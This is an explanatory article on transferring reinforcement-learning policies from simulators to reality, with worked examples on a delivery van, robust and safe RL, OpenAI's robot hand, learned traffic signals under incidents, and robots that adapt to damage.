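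To learn from experience, a policy must also survive its mistakes. Chen and colleagues assume that the policy can get from any state to any other in a limited expected time, and they show that without this assumption the shortfall can grow in proportion to $H$, the worst possible rate. For example, a cart that is wrecked by driving off a ledge can't use what it learned about the ledge's height. Deliberate exploration in the real world is difficult partly for the same reason.

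### How errors add up over an episode

The first premise requires only that the real dynamics be close to the family. The *simulation lemma*, a standard result in reinforcement learning, bounds the effect of a small error.

Suppose any fixed policy runs for an episode of $H$ steps and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, so that its return lies between 0 and $H$. The rewards are the same in the simulator and in reality. For each state and action, the simulator and reality each have a probability distribution over next states. The *total-variation distance* between these two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of next states. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no outcome in common. Ross and Bagnell use the sum of absolute differences, which is twice this distance. Suppose the total-variation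 distance is at most $\varepsilon$ for every state and action.

Now imagine an episode whose first $k$ transitions follow the real dynamics and whose remaining transitions follow the simulator. Call its expected return $J_k$. Then $J_0$ is the return in the simulator. $J_{H-1}$ is the return in reality, because nothing that happens after the last reward matters. Going from $J_{k-1}$ to $J_k$ replaces the rule for one transition, the $k$-th. After that transition $H-k$ rewards remain, worth between 0 and $H-k$ in total. The replacement shifts at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the probability from some next states to others, so it changes the expected return by at most $\varepsilon(H-k)$. Adding up all the replacements gives

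$$|J_{\text{real}}(\pi)-J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)| \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{H-1}\varepsilon\,(H-k) \;=\; \varepsilon\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}$$

With 100 steps and an error of 0.001 per step, the predicted return is off by at most 4.95 out of 100. A policy chosen in the simulator therefore earns at most 9.9 points less in reality than the best real policy, since the simulator may overrate the chosen policy by up to 4.95 and underrate the best one by up to 4.95.

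The limit grows roughly with the square of the episode's length, because an early error can spoil all the later rewards. For 100 steps, the return can't exceed 100, so the limit is useless once it allows an error of more than 100 points, which happens when $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.02. At $\varepsilon = 1$, it allows an error of 4,950 points.

The bound is useless for a van that drives onto a closed bridge, because the simulator gives the true outcome a probability of zero. But a useless bound doesn't mean that the policy will fail, since the closure doesn't affect a van that was going through the tunnel anyway.

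A rare structural error may also have little effect on the average. Suppose the simulator is exact except that it omits a 1-in-50 chance of a blockage at the first step. The total-variation distance at that step is 0.02, and 99 rewards remain, so the average return is off by at most about 2 points in 100. But the policy could lose 99 points on the day of the blockage, so an operator who cares about the worst day can't rely on a bound for the average.

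### The bridge example in numbers

The van example shows how widening the range affects a policy. Suppose the van makes one crossing a day. As before, the tunnel takes 16 minutes and the bridge normally takes 11, but one day in 50 a blockage makes the bridge crossing take 60 minutes. A van that always takes the bridge spends $49\times 11+60=599$ minutes over 50 days, or 11.98 minutes per crossing. This is well below the tunnel's 16, so a policy trained without blockages does reasonably well on average.

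Suppose the engineer hears about the blockages but can change only the range of the bridge time $\theta$. She widens it from 8–14 minutes to 8–60 minutes and samples uniformly. The mean bridge time in training rises to 34 minutes, so the trained policy always takes the tunnel and averages 16 minutes, which is worse than before she widened the range. The wider range includes a 60-minute bridge time, but it makes the bridge slower than the tunnel on about 85% of training days, compared with 2% of real days.

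She could avoid this by setting 98% of the training days to 11 minutes and 2% to 60. The policy would then take the bridge every day and average 11.98 minutes, as before. No distribution over $\theta$ can do better here, because the policy has to choose a crossing before it observes how long the bridge will take.

With advance notice of the blockage, a van can take the bridge on the 49 ordinary days and the tunnel on the day of the blockage. It then takes 555 minutes over 50 days, an average of 11.10 minutes per day.

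| Policy | Ordinary day | Blocked day | Average per crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bridge | 11 min | 60 min | 11.98 min |
| Always tunnel (learned from the wide range) | 16 min | 16 min | 16.00 min |
| Bridge unless blocked | 11 min | 16 min | 11.10 min |

To train this last policy, the engineer has to add a state variable for whether the bridge is open, a rule for how it changes, and an observation, such as a traffic report, that reaches the van before it commits to a route. Without that observation, the van can again only choose between 11.98 and 16, even if the simulator can close the bridge.

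Memory can partly replace the traffic report if the van makes several trips. Suppose the van crosses ten times a day and each blockage lasts all day. With the 98% and 2% weights, the best policy tries the bridge each morning and switches to the tunnel if the first crossing takes an hour. The ten crossings on a blocked day then average 20.4 minutes, and the average over all days is 11.19 minutes, almost as good as with the report.

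This works because the engineer has put hour-long crossings into the training set at the right frequency, and because losing an hour is tolerable. If the training crossing times were drawn uniformly from 8 to 60 minutes, the policy wouldn't test the bridge. The first crossing would take 18 minutes longer than the tunnel on average, while the information would save only about 0.6 minutes on each later trip. The test would make up for the lost time only if at least 30 more trips followed on the same day.

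### Optimizing for the worst case

Another option is to stop averaging. A *robust Markov decision process* replaces the single rule for the dynamics with a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible rules, and the planner looks for the policy that does best under whichever rule in the set is worst for it:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;J_P(\pi)$$

Many methods let the worst case vary independently for each state and action. The planner can then work backwards from the end of the episode, finding the best guaranteed value $V_h(s)$ of each state at step $h$:

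$$V_h(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V_{h+1}(s')\Big]$$

The inner minimum selects the most harmful next-state distribution in the set, and the outer maximum selects the action that performs best under it.

This removes the need to guess how likely each setting is. The real return can't be lower than the guaranteed one, however seldom a random draw would have landed near reality, but only if the set contains the real dynamics. Hu and colleagues analyse a related method that minimizes the largest shortfall relative to the best policy for each system in the set. For systems with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise, they prove that the shortfall in the real world grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{H}$, again assuming that the real system is in the set.

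An engineer could try to satisfy this assumption by making the set very wide, but the policy then becomes cautious everywhere. If the van's set includes any bridge time above 16 minutes and the van gets no warning, the worst-case policy always takes the tunnel. The tunnel is also the better choice under Hu and colleagues' criterion if bridge times range from 8 to 60 minutes, because taking the tunnel wastes at most 8 minutes, while taking the bridge can waste 44. Under either criterion, the van travels for 800 minutes over 50 days instead of 599. The extra time may be worthwhile if the van is carrying blood that must reach an operating theatre within 20 minutes, but it probably isn't for ordinary parcels.

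Suppose $\mathcal{P}$ includes every rule within a total-variation distance $\rho$ of the simulator. At $\rho=0.001$, the simulation lemma limits the damage from the worst rule to 4.95 points out of 100 for any policy. At $\rho=1$, $\mathcal{P}$ contains all possible dynamics and so covers every structural change, but the worst rule sends the system to the worst possible next state whatever action the planner takes. All actions then have the same future consequences, so the planner chooses between them by immediate reward alone.

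A more useful training set would contain the ordinary environments and a few with specific changes, such as a closed bridge or a seized wheel. Developers would first have to write those changes into the simulator. The policy would also need observations that distinguish the changes from ordinary conditions, or it would be cautious even when nothing had changed.

### Unsafe policies from accurate simulators

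The case for randomization is weaker when the policy has to respect a safety limit. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which every simulator is close to reality and randomization still produces an unsafe policy. The example has a starting state and two final states. The risky final state gives 1 point of reward and 1 unit of cost at every later step, and the other gives neither. The goal is to maximize reward while keeping the expected total cost below a limit.

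The example works for any error up to 0.25. Here the error is 0.05 and the discount factor is 0.9, which makes the risky state worth 9 units of both reward and cost. The two actions, A and B, lead to the risky state with probabilities 0.55 and 0.50 in every simulator, but 0.60 and 0.55 in reality. The limit on cost is 4.95.

In simulation, A has a cost of $0.55\times 9=4.95$, exactly the limit, and earns more reward than B, so training selects it. In reality, A's cost is 5.40, which exceeds the limit, and only B, at 4.95, is safe. Changing the weights on the simulators makes no difference, because they all share the same error.

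A smaller error causes a smaller violation. If the error were 0.001 instead of 0.05, A would exceed the new limit by only 0.009 units. But simulators that are close to the real dynamics still don't guarantee safety, because training pushes the policy up to the limit in simulation and leaves no margin for an error that all the simulators share.

As and colleagues propose creating a margin by adding a penalty to the cost wherever predictions of the next state vary widely across simulators drawn from the family. Using a discounted form of the simulation lemma, they prove that the resulting policy is safe if the penalty is at least as large as the harm that the actual mismatch between simulation and reality can cause. On two real robotic platforms, policies trained this way without any real data stayed within their safety limits.

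The method is useful when the spread among simulators indicates how wrong they might be, but it may not indicate this for a structural change. The van's simulators predict bridge times from 8 to 14 minutes, and that spread is the same whether or not a lorry has overturned. The engineer could increase the penalty until the van avoided the bridge, but the van would then avoid it on ordinary days too.

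### A robot hand in a rubber glove

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), which trained a policy entirely in simulation to manipulate a Rubik's cube with a five-fingered robot hand. Existing software computed the moves to solve the puzzle, and the policy had to carry them out without dropping the cube.

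The team used *automatic domain randomization*. Training starts in a single simulator with calibrated parameters. The program regularly tests the policy with one parameter at the edge of its range, then widens the range if the policy does well and narrows it if the policy does badly.

Automatically widened ranges worked much better than ranges chosen by hand. Akkaya and colleagues compared two policies with the same training time on the simpler task of turning a block to a requested orientation. On the real hand, the policy with hand-chosen ranges averaged 2.7 successes in a row, and the policy with automatically widened ranges averaged 13.3. A policy trained for longer and at larger scale reached 32.0, out of a maximum of 50. With the cube, the best policy completed a full scramble, which is as hard as solving it, in two of ten trials.

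The team then tested the real hand under conditions that training had not included. They put a rubber glove on it, strapped several fingers together, covered the hand and cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The policy still completed several rotations and flips of the cube under each condition. Strapping fingers together looks like a structural change, so this result seems to contradict the argument so far.

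Memory is probably part of the explanation. The policy was a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. In 10,000 simulated trials, its first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later flips, which eventually took about 4 seconds. When the researchers erased the internal state in the middle of a trial, the policy slowed down again and then recovered. They also trained a small separate network to predict from the internal state whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, and it was more than 80% accurate even though nobody had trained the policy to store this information.

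Another simulated test disabled a random joint in the middle of a trial. The policy's failure rate jumped, then gradually fell as the policy used its memory to adjust. But the policy never did quite as well as in trials where the joint was broken from the start, and in those trials it did worse than with an intact hand.

Random disturbances may be the other part. Akkaya and colleagues' method couldn't randomize an effect missing from the simulator, so they generated a new neural network with random weights for each training episode. This network received the positions of the fingertips and the cube, and its output distorted the commands to the joints and pushed and twisted the pieces of the cube. Its weights stayed the same throughout the episode, so the disturbances followed a consistent rule that a policy with memory could learn to counteract. In tests of transfer between simulations, random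 networks worked better than networks trained to make the task as hard as possible, which the researchers attribute to the random networks' greater variety.

These disturbances make the simulator family much larger than its list of physical parameters suggests. It includes many worlds in which joints don't move as commanded and the cube moves as if something were pushing it. The glove changes friction and the shape of the fingers, and training varied both. The straps restrict how the fingers move, which the distorted commands and the randomized joint limits could partly imitate. The perturbed hands may therefore have been closer to the training family than they look, but the team didn't test this. They also didn't count successes under the perturbations, so it isn't known how much performance fell or how much the memory and the random forces each contributed.

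The hand also had advantages that the van lacks. Its policy received new measurements 12.5 times a second, so it could detect a failed movement almost at once and usually try again. The right response to a strap was also a small change to what the policy already did, such as a slightly different grip on the cube. When the bridge is blocked, the first mistake delays the van by an hour, and the right response is to take the tunnel, which was never the better choice in training. Adding random forces that slowed the van by a minute or two in training wouldn't make the tunnel the better choice. Forces strong enough to make the bridge slower than the tunnel on most training days would teach the policy to avoid the bridge altogether, as the wide range did.

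The hand experiment is therefore good evidence that broad randomization with memory can handle some changes nobody listed in advance. It is weaker evidence about changes that require an entirely different course of action or leave no time to adjust.

Akkaya and colleagues corrected structural errors where they could identify them. In their earlier simulator, the two outer joints of each finger moved by about the same amount on each command, but in the real hand, as in a human one, the inner one bends first. They added a tendon and pulleys to the simulated fingers and calibrated the new model against recorded movements. On a simplified cube, a policy trained in the old simulator averaged 4.8 face rotations on the real hand over ten trials, and one trained in the new simulator averaged 14.3. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the tendon from that of the calibration.

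## Traffic jams and road incidents as changes of dynamics

A learned traffic-light controller has to handle rush hours busier than any in its training, as well as crashes, roadworks and drivers who leave their usual routes. A busier rush hour can change just one parameter, the number of cars per hour. But past a certain point the extra cars cause a jam, and a jammed road behaves differently from a busy one.

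### How a road jams

The flow on a road, $q$, is the number of vehicles that pass a point each hour. It equals the density $k$, in vehicles per kilometre, times the speed $v$:

$$q = k\,v$$

A lane with 20 cars per kilometre, all moving at 60 kilometres per hour, carries 1,200 cars an hour. At 40 cars per kilometre, drivers might slow to 45 kilometres per hour, and the lane would carry 1,800. At 100 cars per kilometre, they might crawl at 8, and the flow would fall to 800. Extra cars increase the flow until the lane reaches its capacity, and then reduce it.

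Flow across whole networks rises and falls in the same way. In *Slower but Faster*, Dailisan, Akbarzadeh and Helbing (2026) simulated an irregular network of 16 roundabouts at three times the base demand, with periodic surges. Average flow rose to about 260 vehicles an hour at a density of 13 vehicles per kilometre, then collapsed to about 20 vehicles an hour at 80 vehicles per kilometre. Cars circulating in one roundabout blocked the next, and cars waiting to enter found no gaps. Traffic kept flowing under the same demand when the roundabouts were on a regular grid, so demand alone didn't cause the collapse.

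A jam also tends to outlast its cause. Once a queue has formed on a motorway, vehicles leave the front of it at a lower rate than the road carried just before the queue formed. Traffic engineers call this the *capacity drop*. Suppose a lane carries up to 2,000 cars an hour in free flow, but only 1,800 when cars have to accelerate out of a queue. If 1,900 cars arrive each hour, traffic flows freely as long as no queue has formed, but an existing queue keeps growing.

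### A queue at a traffic light

A two-lane road leads to a traffic light that is green for 30 seconds of every minute. During green, one car leaves each lane every 2 seconds, so up to 30 cars can leave per minute. If 24 arrive per minute, 12 of them queue during the red phase, and the queue clears 20 seconds into the green. The queue would remain stable with 20% more traffic.

Then a lorry breaks down and closes one lane at the stop line. Now only 15 cars can leave per minute while 24 still arrive, so the queue grows by 9 cars a minute. If the block behind the light is 300 metres long and each queued car takes up 7.5 metres, its two lanes hold 80 cars. Starting from the usual 12, the queue fills the block in about eight minutes. After that, a green light at the previous junction lets hardly any cars through, and drivers who enter anyway may get stuck in the junction and block the cross traffic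 too.

The right action also changes. A single lane needs 48 seconds of green per minute to let 24 cars through. If the cross street's traffic can clear in the remaining time, the controller should extend the green. Otherwise no timing at this light will stop the queue from growing, and the lights upstream should hold cars back.

A controller that measures only queues may mistake the closed lane for a surge in demand. With both lanes open, 39 arrivals per minute would also make the queue grow by 9 cars per minute. But 30 cars would then leave per minute instead of 15, so the next junction would receive twice as much traffic.

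### Whether a jam is a structural change

Whether a traffic jam is a structural change depends on the simulator. In the earlier bridge example, the simulated crossing time doesn't depend on how many other vehicles are on the bridge. A simulator like that can't produce a growing queue, so any serious jam is a structural change from its dynamics.

Other simulators produce jams from their own rules. *LightSim* (2026) divides each road into short cells and moves traffic into the next cell only if there is room, so queues form and spread upstream. When demand was 30% above capacity, queues grew under every controller, but a learned controller still outperformed a fixed schedule. SUMO, an open-source program common in traffic research, simulates individual cars, each of which adjusts its speed to the car ahead. In such simulators, a rush-hour jam is at most a state the policy has not seen, and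 an engineer can include it in training by raising the demand.

A simulated jam can have the wrong structure once it turns into gridlock. When a car has been stuck for too long, the traffic simulator SUMO "teleports" it, removing it from the jam and putting it back further along its route. In the gridlocked network of roundabouts, this happened to about 1,350 cars per run, compared with 263 when ordinary sensor-driven signals controlled the junctions. A policy trained under this rule could learn to risk gridlock, because the simulator clears part of it automatically.

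Crashes, closed lanes and mass rerouting may be missing from both kinds of simulator. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) points out that SUMO has no built-in model of an incident. Many experiments also give each car a fixed route. Dailisan and colleagues switched rerouting off to compare control methods on the same traffic, but this means the simulated drivers never turn onto side streets to avoid a blocked road. For a simulator that models queues, heavier demand is therefore a parametric change, while a crash is a structural change unless someone has added crashes to the simulator.

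### Tests with unfamiliar demand

In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Rodrigues and Azevedo (2019) ran an early test of learned signals under both kinds of change. They simulated one four-way junction, with demand based on sensor data from a real one. Every 10 seconds, their policy chose which streams of traffic got a green light, using the longest queue in each stream and the time since its last green. They compared it with a fixed schedule and with *actuated control*, a common method that extends a green light while cars keep arriving.

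On an ordinary morning, the average trip took 202 seconds under the learned policy, 300 under actuated control and 341 under the fixed schedule. To imitate the end of a concert, the researchers multiplied the traffic from the north by 2.5 for two hours. A policy trained only on ordinary mornings performed much worse than one trained with the surge, and its results were erratic. Even under the policy trained with the surge, the average trip took 306 seconds, compared with 319 under actuated control, so the learned policy's advantage over actuated control shrank from 33% to 4%. But a policy already trained on ordinary mornings needed only a couple more simulated mornings to adjust to the surge.

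Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, studied demand more systematically. They also simulated a single junction, but they made actuated control a stronger baseline by re-optimizing its timings for each test. They trained one policy on demand pattern A alone and another on patterns A, B and C. On pattern A, both policies cut average delay by 11% to 32%, depending on the direction of travel.

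Test pattern D differed most from A, with a dissimilarity of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. On D, the policy trained only on A delayed eastbound traffic more than actuated control did. The policy trained on three patterns still beat actuated control in most directions and did slightly worse only on two left turns that 60 cars an hour used. On pattern E, which had a dissimilarity to A of 0.22, both policies did well.

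These results fit the earlier argument about domain randomization, because demand is a parameter and training on more of its values helped. But pattern D was also less new to the second policy, since D's dissimilarity to B was only 0.35. The tests kept demand between 50% and 105% of the junction's capacity. At much higher demand, most green phases reach their maximum length, so learned and actuated signals both behave much like a fixed schedule.

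### Incidents at a single junction

Rodrigues and Azevedo also simulated two incidents. They represented a full road block by setting the number of cars arriving from the east to zero for two hours. In the simulator this only changes demand, although a real road block would leave a queue somewhere. The other incident did change the dynamics, because it closed the left-most lanes of one approach for 50 metres and passing drivers slowed down.

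When an incident closed lanes, a policy trained only on ordinary mornings did much worse than one trained on the incident, and in extreme cases travel times almost tripled. The policy trained on the incident averaged 258 seconds, compared with 324 for actuated control and 402 for the fixed schedule. But the incident closed the same lanes during the same two hours of every simulated morning, so the result shows only that a policy can learn to handle one particular incident, which is much easier than handling incidents in general.

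Their third type of disturbance, failing sensors, is an observation mismatch, because the traffic itself doesn't change. Sensors failed in bursts, about 16% of the time, and reported an empty lane during each failure. A policy trained with these failures averaged 315 seconds. The average fell to 222 seconds when the researchers also used *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it doesn't depend too heavily on any one input.

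Policies never trained on disruptions don't always fail badly. *Adaptive Coordination Offsets for Signalized Arterial Intersections using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested such a policy on a series of traffic lights along a main road. When demand surged at midday, the policy's delays rose less than the baseline's. When lanes closed, its delays were usually lower than the baseline's, but they varied more and were sometimes higher. The policy handled the parametric change in demand more reliably than the structural change caused by lane closures.

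### Incidents in a whole network

Tests at one junction leave out two of the worst effects of an incident, the spread of queues to other junctions and the rerouting of drivers. In *How Well Do Reinforcement Learning Approaches Cope With Disruptions?*, Korecki, Dailisan and Helbing (2023) studied several popular learning methods under large, unpredictable variations. According to a later summary by Dailisan and colleagues, learned control gets worse under disruptions and unfamiliar demand, and simple self-organizing signals can outperform it.

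Self-organizing signals follow fixed rules that use only local measurements. One example, Analytic+, scores each stream of traffic by dividing the number of cars it could serve by the time needed to switch to that stream and clear it. It serves the highest-scoring stream unless another queue has become dangerously long. Korecki and Helbing published this method, so a comparison by researchers with no stake in it is useful.

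Nguyen and colleagues built T-REX, an extension of SUMO that blocks random lanes at random times by placing stationary vehicles in them. Drivers who come within stopping distance of the blockage, about 63 metres at 50 kilometres per hour, slow to 8 kilometres per hour and try to change lanes early.

T-REX also models who learns of the incident and who changes route. Drivers may hear about it on the radio or online, see a roadside sign, or notice an unusual delay. Those who know about it then reroute with probability

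$$\kappa=\frac{1}{1+e^{-V}},\qquad V = 2.5\,\Delta p+2.5\,\Delta w-5$$

Here $\Delta p$ measures how much the best choice of road now differs from the usual one, and $\Delta w$ is the relative saving in travel cost. The probability is below 1% when both are 0 and reaches 50% when both are 1. The team had no data on how drivers respond to incident reports, so it assumed or inferred these numbers.

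The researchers tested four learning methods:

- **IDQN**: each junction learns separately, from detailed data on its own lanes.
- **IPPO**: junctions also learn separately, but with a different algorithm.
- **MPLight**: all junctions share one network, which compares the queues entering and leaving each junction.
- **FMA2C**: regional "managers" set goals for the individual junctions.

They compared these with simple rules. *Greedy* control gives a green light to the streams with the most approaching cars, and *max-pressure* control gives it to the streams where the queues before the junction most exceed the queues after it.

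Nguyen and colleagues tested policies trained without incidents in simulations with about two incidents per simulated hour. They left out IPPO, which had overfitted in training. The table gives average travel times in seconds, first without incidents and then with them.

| Controller | Artificial grid, 16 junctions | Cologne corridor, 3 junctions | Cologne region, 8 junctions | Ingolstadt corridor, 7 junctions |
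|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDQN | 152 → 235 | 130 → 215 | 86 → 153 | 73 → 185 |
| MPLight | 159 → 192 | 124 → 218 | 93 → 129 | 83 → 153 |
| FMA2C | 247 → 269 | 171 → 248 | 158 → 292 | 141 → 189 |
| Max-pressure | 161 → 194 | 178 → 266 | 100 → 133 | 81 → 137 |

A closed lane increases delay under any controller. IDQN's delay increased most, by an average of 87% over the four networks, compared with 55% for MPLight and 43% for both FMA2C and max-pressure. This may be because IDQN relies on detailed local data, which change a lot when a lane is blocked. FMA2C's small increase is less impressive because its delays were the longest or nearly the longest even without incidents.

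### Whether simple rules hold up better

Max-pressure had the shortest travel times under incidents on the Ingolstadt corridor and came within a few seconds of the best on two other networks, but it was the slowest on the Cologne corridor. That experiment didn't include greedy control, which did well in another where the learned methods trained on incidents. On the grid, incidents raised greedy control's travel time from 145 to 161 seconds and IDQN's from 146 to 192. Simple rules were also fastest under incidents on both Cologne networks, with greedy control fastest in the region and the fixed schedule fastest on the corridor. If anything, these comparisons favour the learned methods, because Nguyen and colleagues took their figures from the best stretch of training.

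On the largest network, the Ingolstadt region with 21 junctions, the order reversed. IDQN averaged 263 seconds under incidents, against 309 for the fixed schedule and 334 for greedy control. Max-pressure needed 551 seconds even without incidents, much worse than choosing phases at random. Simple rules held up better on the smaller networks, but a city would have to test any rule on its own streets.

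Rules also contain assumptions about dynamics. Max-pressure tends not to send cars into a full block, because the queue there lowers the priority of movements into it. But if a crash closes an approach, the queue behind it doesn't shrink, and max-pressure may keep giving green to cars that can't move. The designers of AcoLight, another self-organizing signal in the simulations by Dailisan and colleagues, anticipated this situation, so the signal ends a green phase early when blocked lanes prevent cars from passing.

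### What training on incidents achieved

Adding incidents to the training showed no general benefit. Nguyen and colleagues compared policies trained with and without incidents on the same kind of incident tests, using three methods on five road networks. Training on incidents reduced travel times in only 7 of the 15 cases. For MPLight in the Cologne region, it raised the average travel time from 129 to 224 seconds. Results varied widely from run to run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

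The researchers suggest that the policies overfitted to the particular incidents they trained on. The amount of training may matter too. IDQN and MPLight trained for 100 simulated hours, with about 200 incidents spread over all the roads of a network. FMA2C trained for 1,400 hours, and training on incidents helped it on four of the five networks. The methods differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

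Another likely reason is that the policies had no input that directly indicated a blocked lane. They had to infer it from queues, waiting times or traffic flows, which a surge in demand also changes. The van in the bridge example had the same difficulty when it got no traffic report. Nguyen and colleagues likewise conclude that exposure to incidents doesn't help without "explicit incident-awareness", though they didn't test policies that had it.

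*Antifragile perimeter control* (Sun, Makridis and colleagues, 2024) offers some support. The team trained a policy to regulate traffic between two regions of a city. Their method tracked how fast traffic conditions were changing and whether the change was speeding up, so that the policy could anticipate disruptions. The policy's lead over a model-based planner and another learned controller grew with the size of the disruptions. The team also changed the learning algorithm in other ways, so the benefit may not come from these measurements alone.

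Continued learning after incidents began had mixed results in T-REX. On the grid, IDQN's travel time jumped from about 150 to nearly 400 seconds and then slowly recovered, while MPLight and FMA2C got worse over time. In the Ingolstadt region, FMA2C kept improving and settled at 303 seconds, better than greedy control. These results are much less encouraging than the quick adaptation to a concert crowd at one junction. On a real street, drivers would also face delays during the hours when the controller was still learning.

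*Traffic Signal Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning Toward Enhanced Resilience of Urban Road Networks* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Under severe disruptions, its learned signals improved a measure of resilience by 24% to 69% over conventional control. According to a news release, AlphaGalileo's *AI-enabled traffic signals help urban road networks recover faster from disruption*, the team represented disruptions by cutting the capacity of selected roads by 25%, 50% or 75%. The model already has a capacity for each road, so these cuts change its parameters. Each simulation step represented a full round of drivers learning and changing their routes from one day to the next, so the result is more relevant to a bridge that stays partly closed for weeks than to the first half-hour after a crash.

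### Incidents that somebody thought to model

All these tests ran in simulators, so they included only incidents that somebody had thought to model. This weakens the evidence from the successes more than the evidence from the failures. A blocked lane is outside the training family of a policy that trained without incidents, even though T-REX can simulate it, so the policy's losses are evidence of what a change outside the family can do. When a policy trains on T-REX's incidents and then copes with more of them, its success shows only that it can handle a larger family.

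Real incidents also have features that T-REX leaves out. Police officers may wave cars through red lights, a crash may destroy a sensor, or a power cut may disable the traffic lights, which has previously stranded robotaxis in gridlock. These complications could make real losses larger than simulated ones. Real losses could also be smaller, because drivers squeeze past obstacles and control-room staff can step in. The simulated travel times are therefore a poor guide to how many minutes a real crash would add to a trip.

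### Learned signals on real streets

Field evidence could settle some of this, but little of it concerns incidents. In 2025, Nguyen and colleagues described learned signal control as largely undeployed in real cities. *Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported that a language model trained with reinforcement learning was managing signals that affect more than 55,000 drivers a day, with average queues more than 5% shorter and operators' workload halved. The queue average reveals little about how well the system handles crashes, since a few bad hours hardly change it. Human operators also remain involved, so a good outcome after a crash might be due to them.

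The closest field result on incidents comes from a learned speed-limit policy on Interstate 24. Zhang and colleagues report that it responded faster to unexpected congestion and that the rate of secondary crashes, which result from an earlier crash, fell by 50%. This figure is as preliminary as the one for all crashes. The policy also had an easier task than a traffic-light policy, because speed limits should respond in the same way to a crash and a busy on-ramp. A traffic light behind a closed lane may have to do the opposite of what it learned and hold back a long queue that would normally get more green time.

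## Broken parts and robots that adapt to them

When a robot's motor fails, a command that used to be right now has the wrong effect. If a knee of a four-legged robot loses power, the command that used to hold up that corner of the body lets it drop, and the robot may tip over within a step. But a robot can often learn within seconds what its commands now do. Several research groups have built controllers that use this ability, and some cope with damage that nobody simulated.

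### Why feedback alone may not be enough

Most robots already correct their errors by feedback. Suppose the delivery cart is $x_t$ degrees off course, and its controller always issues a steering command of $u_t=-0.5\,x_t$. If one unit of steering turns the cart by $b$ degrees, the next error is

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+b\,u_t=(1-0.5\,b)\,x_t$$

Feedback can cope with an action whose effect has weakened, but not with one whose effect has vanished or reversed. On a healthy cart, $b=1$ and the error halves at every step. If the steering weakens to 40% of its strength, $b=0.4$ and the error still shrinks by a fifth at every step. If the steering fails completely, $b=0$ and the error stays the same. If the motor connections are swapped, $b=-1$ and each correction increases the error by 50%, so an error of 10 degrees grows to about 76 degrees in five steps.

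A damaged legged robot may also need a different way of moving. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (Turrisi, Pali and colleagues, 2026) explains that an intact four-legged robot typically trots, one with a dead leg has to shift its load onto the other three, and one with two dead legs often has to drag its body along the ground. The type of fault matters too, because a robot can lean on a leg with a locked joint, but a leg with a joint that has lost power and swings freely folds under it. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (Gravina, Rossini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between these two faults.

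A controller *adapts during deployment* if data collected after the dynamics change alter how it responds to the same observation. The cart's formula doesn't adapt, because it gives the same steering for the same error regardless of what happened before. An adaptive version would estimate $b$ from the last few steps, find that it is negative, and steer the other way.

### Searching a repertoire of gaits

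Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, prepared a six-legged robot for damage by giving it thousands of ways to walk. They simulated the intact robot and described each gait with 36 numbers that set how far and when each joint swings. They sorted the gaits by the share of time that each leg touches the ground. Five levels for each of six legs give 15,625 combinations, and a search algorithm kept the fastest gait it found for each one. The finished map held about 13,000 gaits with their simulated speeds. Building it took millions of simulated trials, but engineers need to do this only once for each robot design.

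When the real robot's performance drops, it picks a promising gait from the map, tries it, and measures its own speed with a depth camera. The result changes the predictions for similar gaits as well. The method uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar inputs give similar outputs. If one ignores measurement noise, the prediction for gait $x$ after one trial of gait $x_1$ is

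$$\mu(x)=m(x)+k(x,x_1)\,\big[\,y_1-m(x_1)\,\big]$$

Here $m$ is the speed in the map, $y_1$ is the measured speed, and $k$ is the similarity of the two gaits, from 0 to 1. Suppose the map gives 0.30 metres per second for a gait, but the damaged robot reaches only 0.05. The predicted speed then falls by 0.20 for a gait with similarity 0.8 and by only 0.025 for one with similarity 0.1. One bad trial can therefore rule out a whole group of similar gaits.

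The robot chooses the next gait by weighing predicted speed against uncertainty, so it sometimes tries a kind of gait it knows little about. It stops searching when a measured speed exceeds 90% of the best speed the map still predicts for any gait.

Cully and colleagues tested the robot 40 times in each condition and compared the results with those of a standard hand-designed gait. Speeds are in metres per second, and the new gaits' speeds are medians.

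| Condition | Standard gait | Gait found by trial |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

With damaged or missing legs, the robot typically needed eight trials and 66 seconds to find a new gait, though the slowest runs took over two minutes. The same method worked for an eight-joint robot arm that had to drop a ball into a bin. Across 14 kinds of damage, such as a joint stuck at 45 degrees, the arm usually recovered in under 30 seconds.

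The simulation included no damage, so a robot with a missing leg lay well outside the simulator family. The method worked because it needs only one stored gait that still works after the damage, even if the simulator's predictions no longer hold. When the robot lost its middle left leg, most of the gaits that the map rated as fast failed, but a few that hardly used that leg still worked. Ordinary training would have kept only one of the 13,000 gaits. Without the map, a standard search over the 36 numbers found no working gait.

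Adapting to damage also requires a body that can do the task in more than one way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) observes that good behaviours for an intact robot still work after damage mainly in complex robots, such as humanoids and those with many legs. A cart with two driven wheels has no alternative way of driving to switch to when one motor fails.

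### A model that learns from the last few steps

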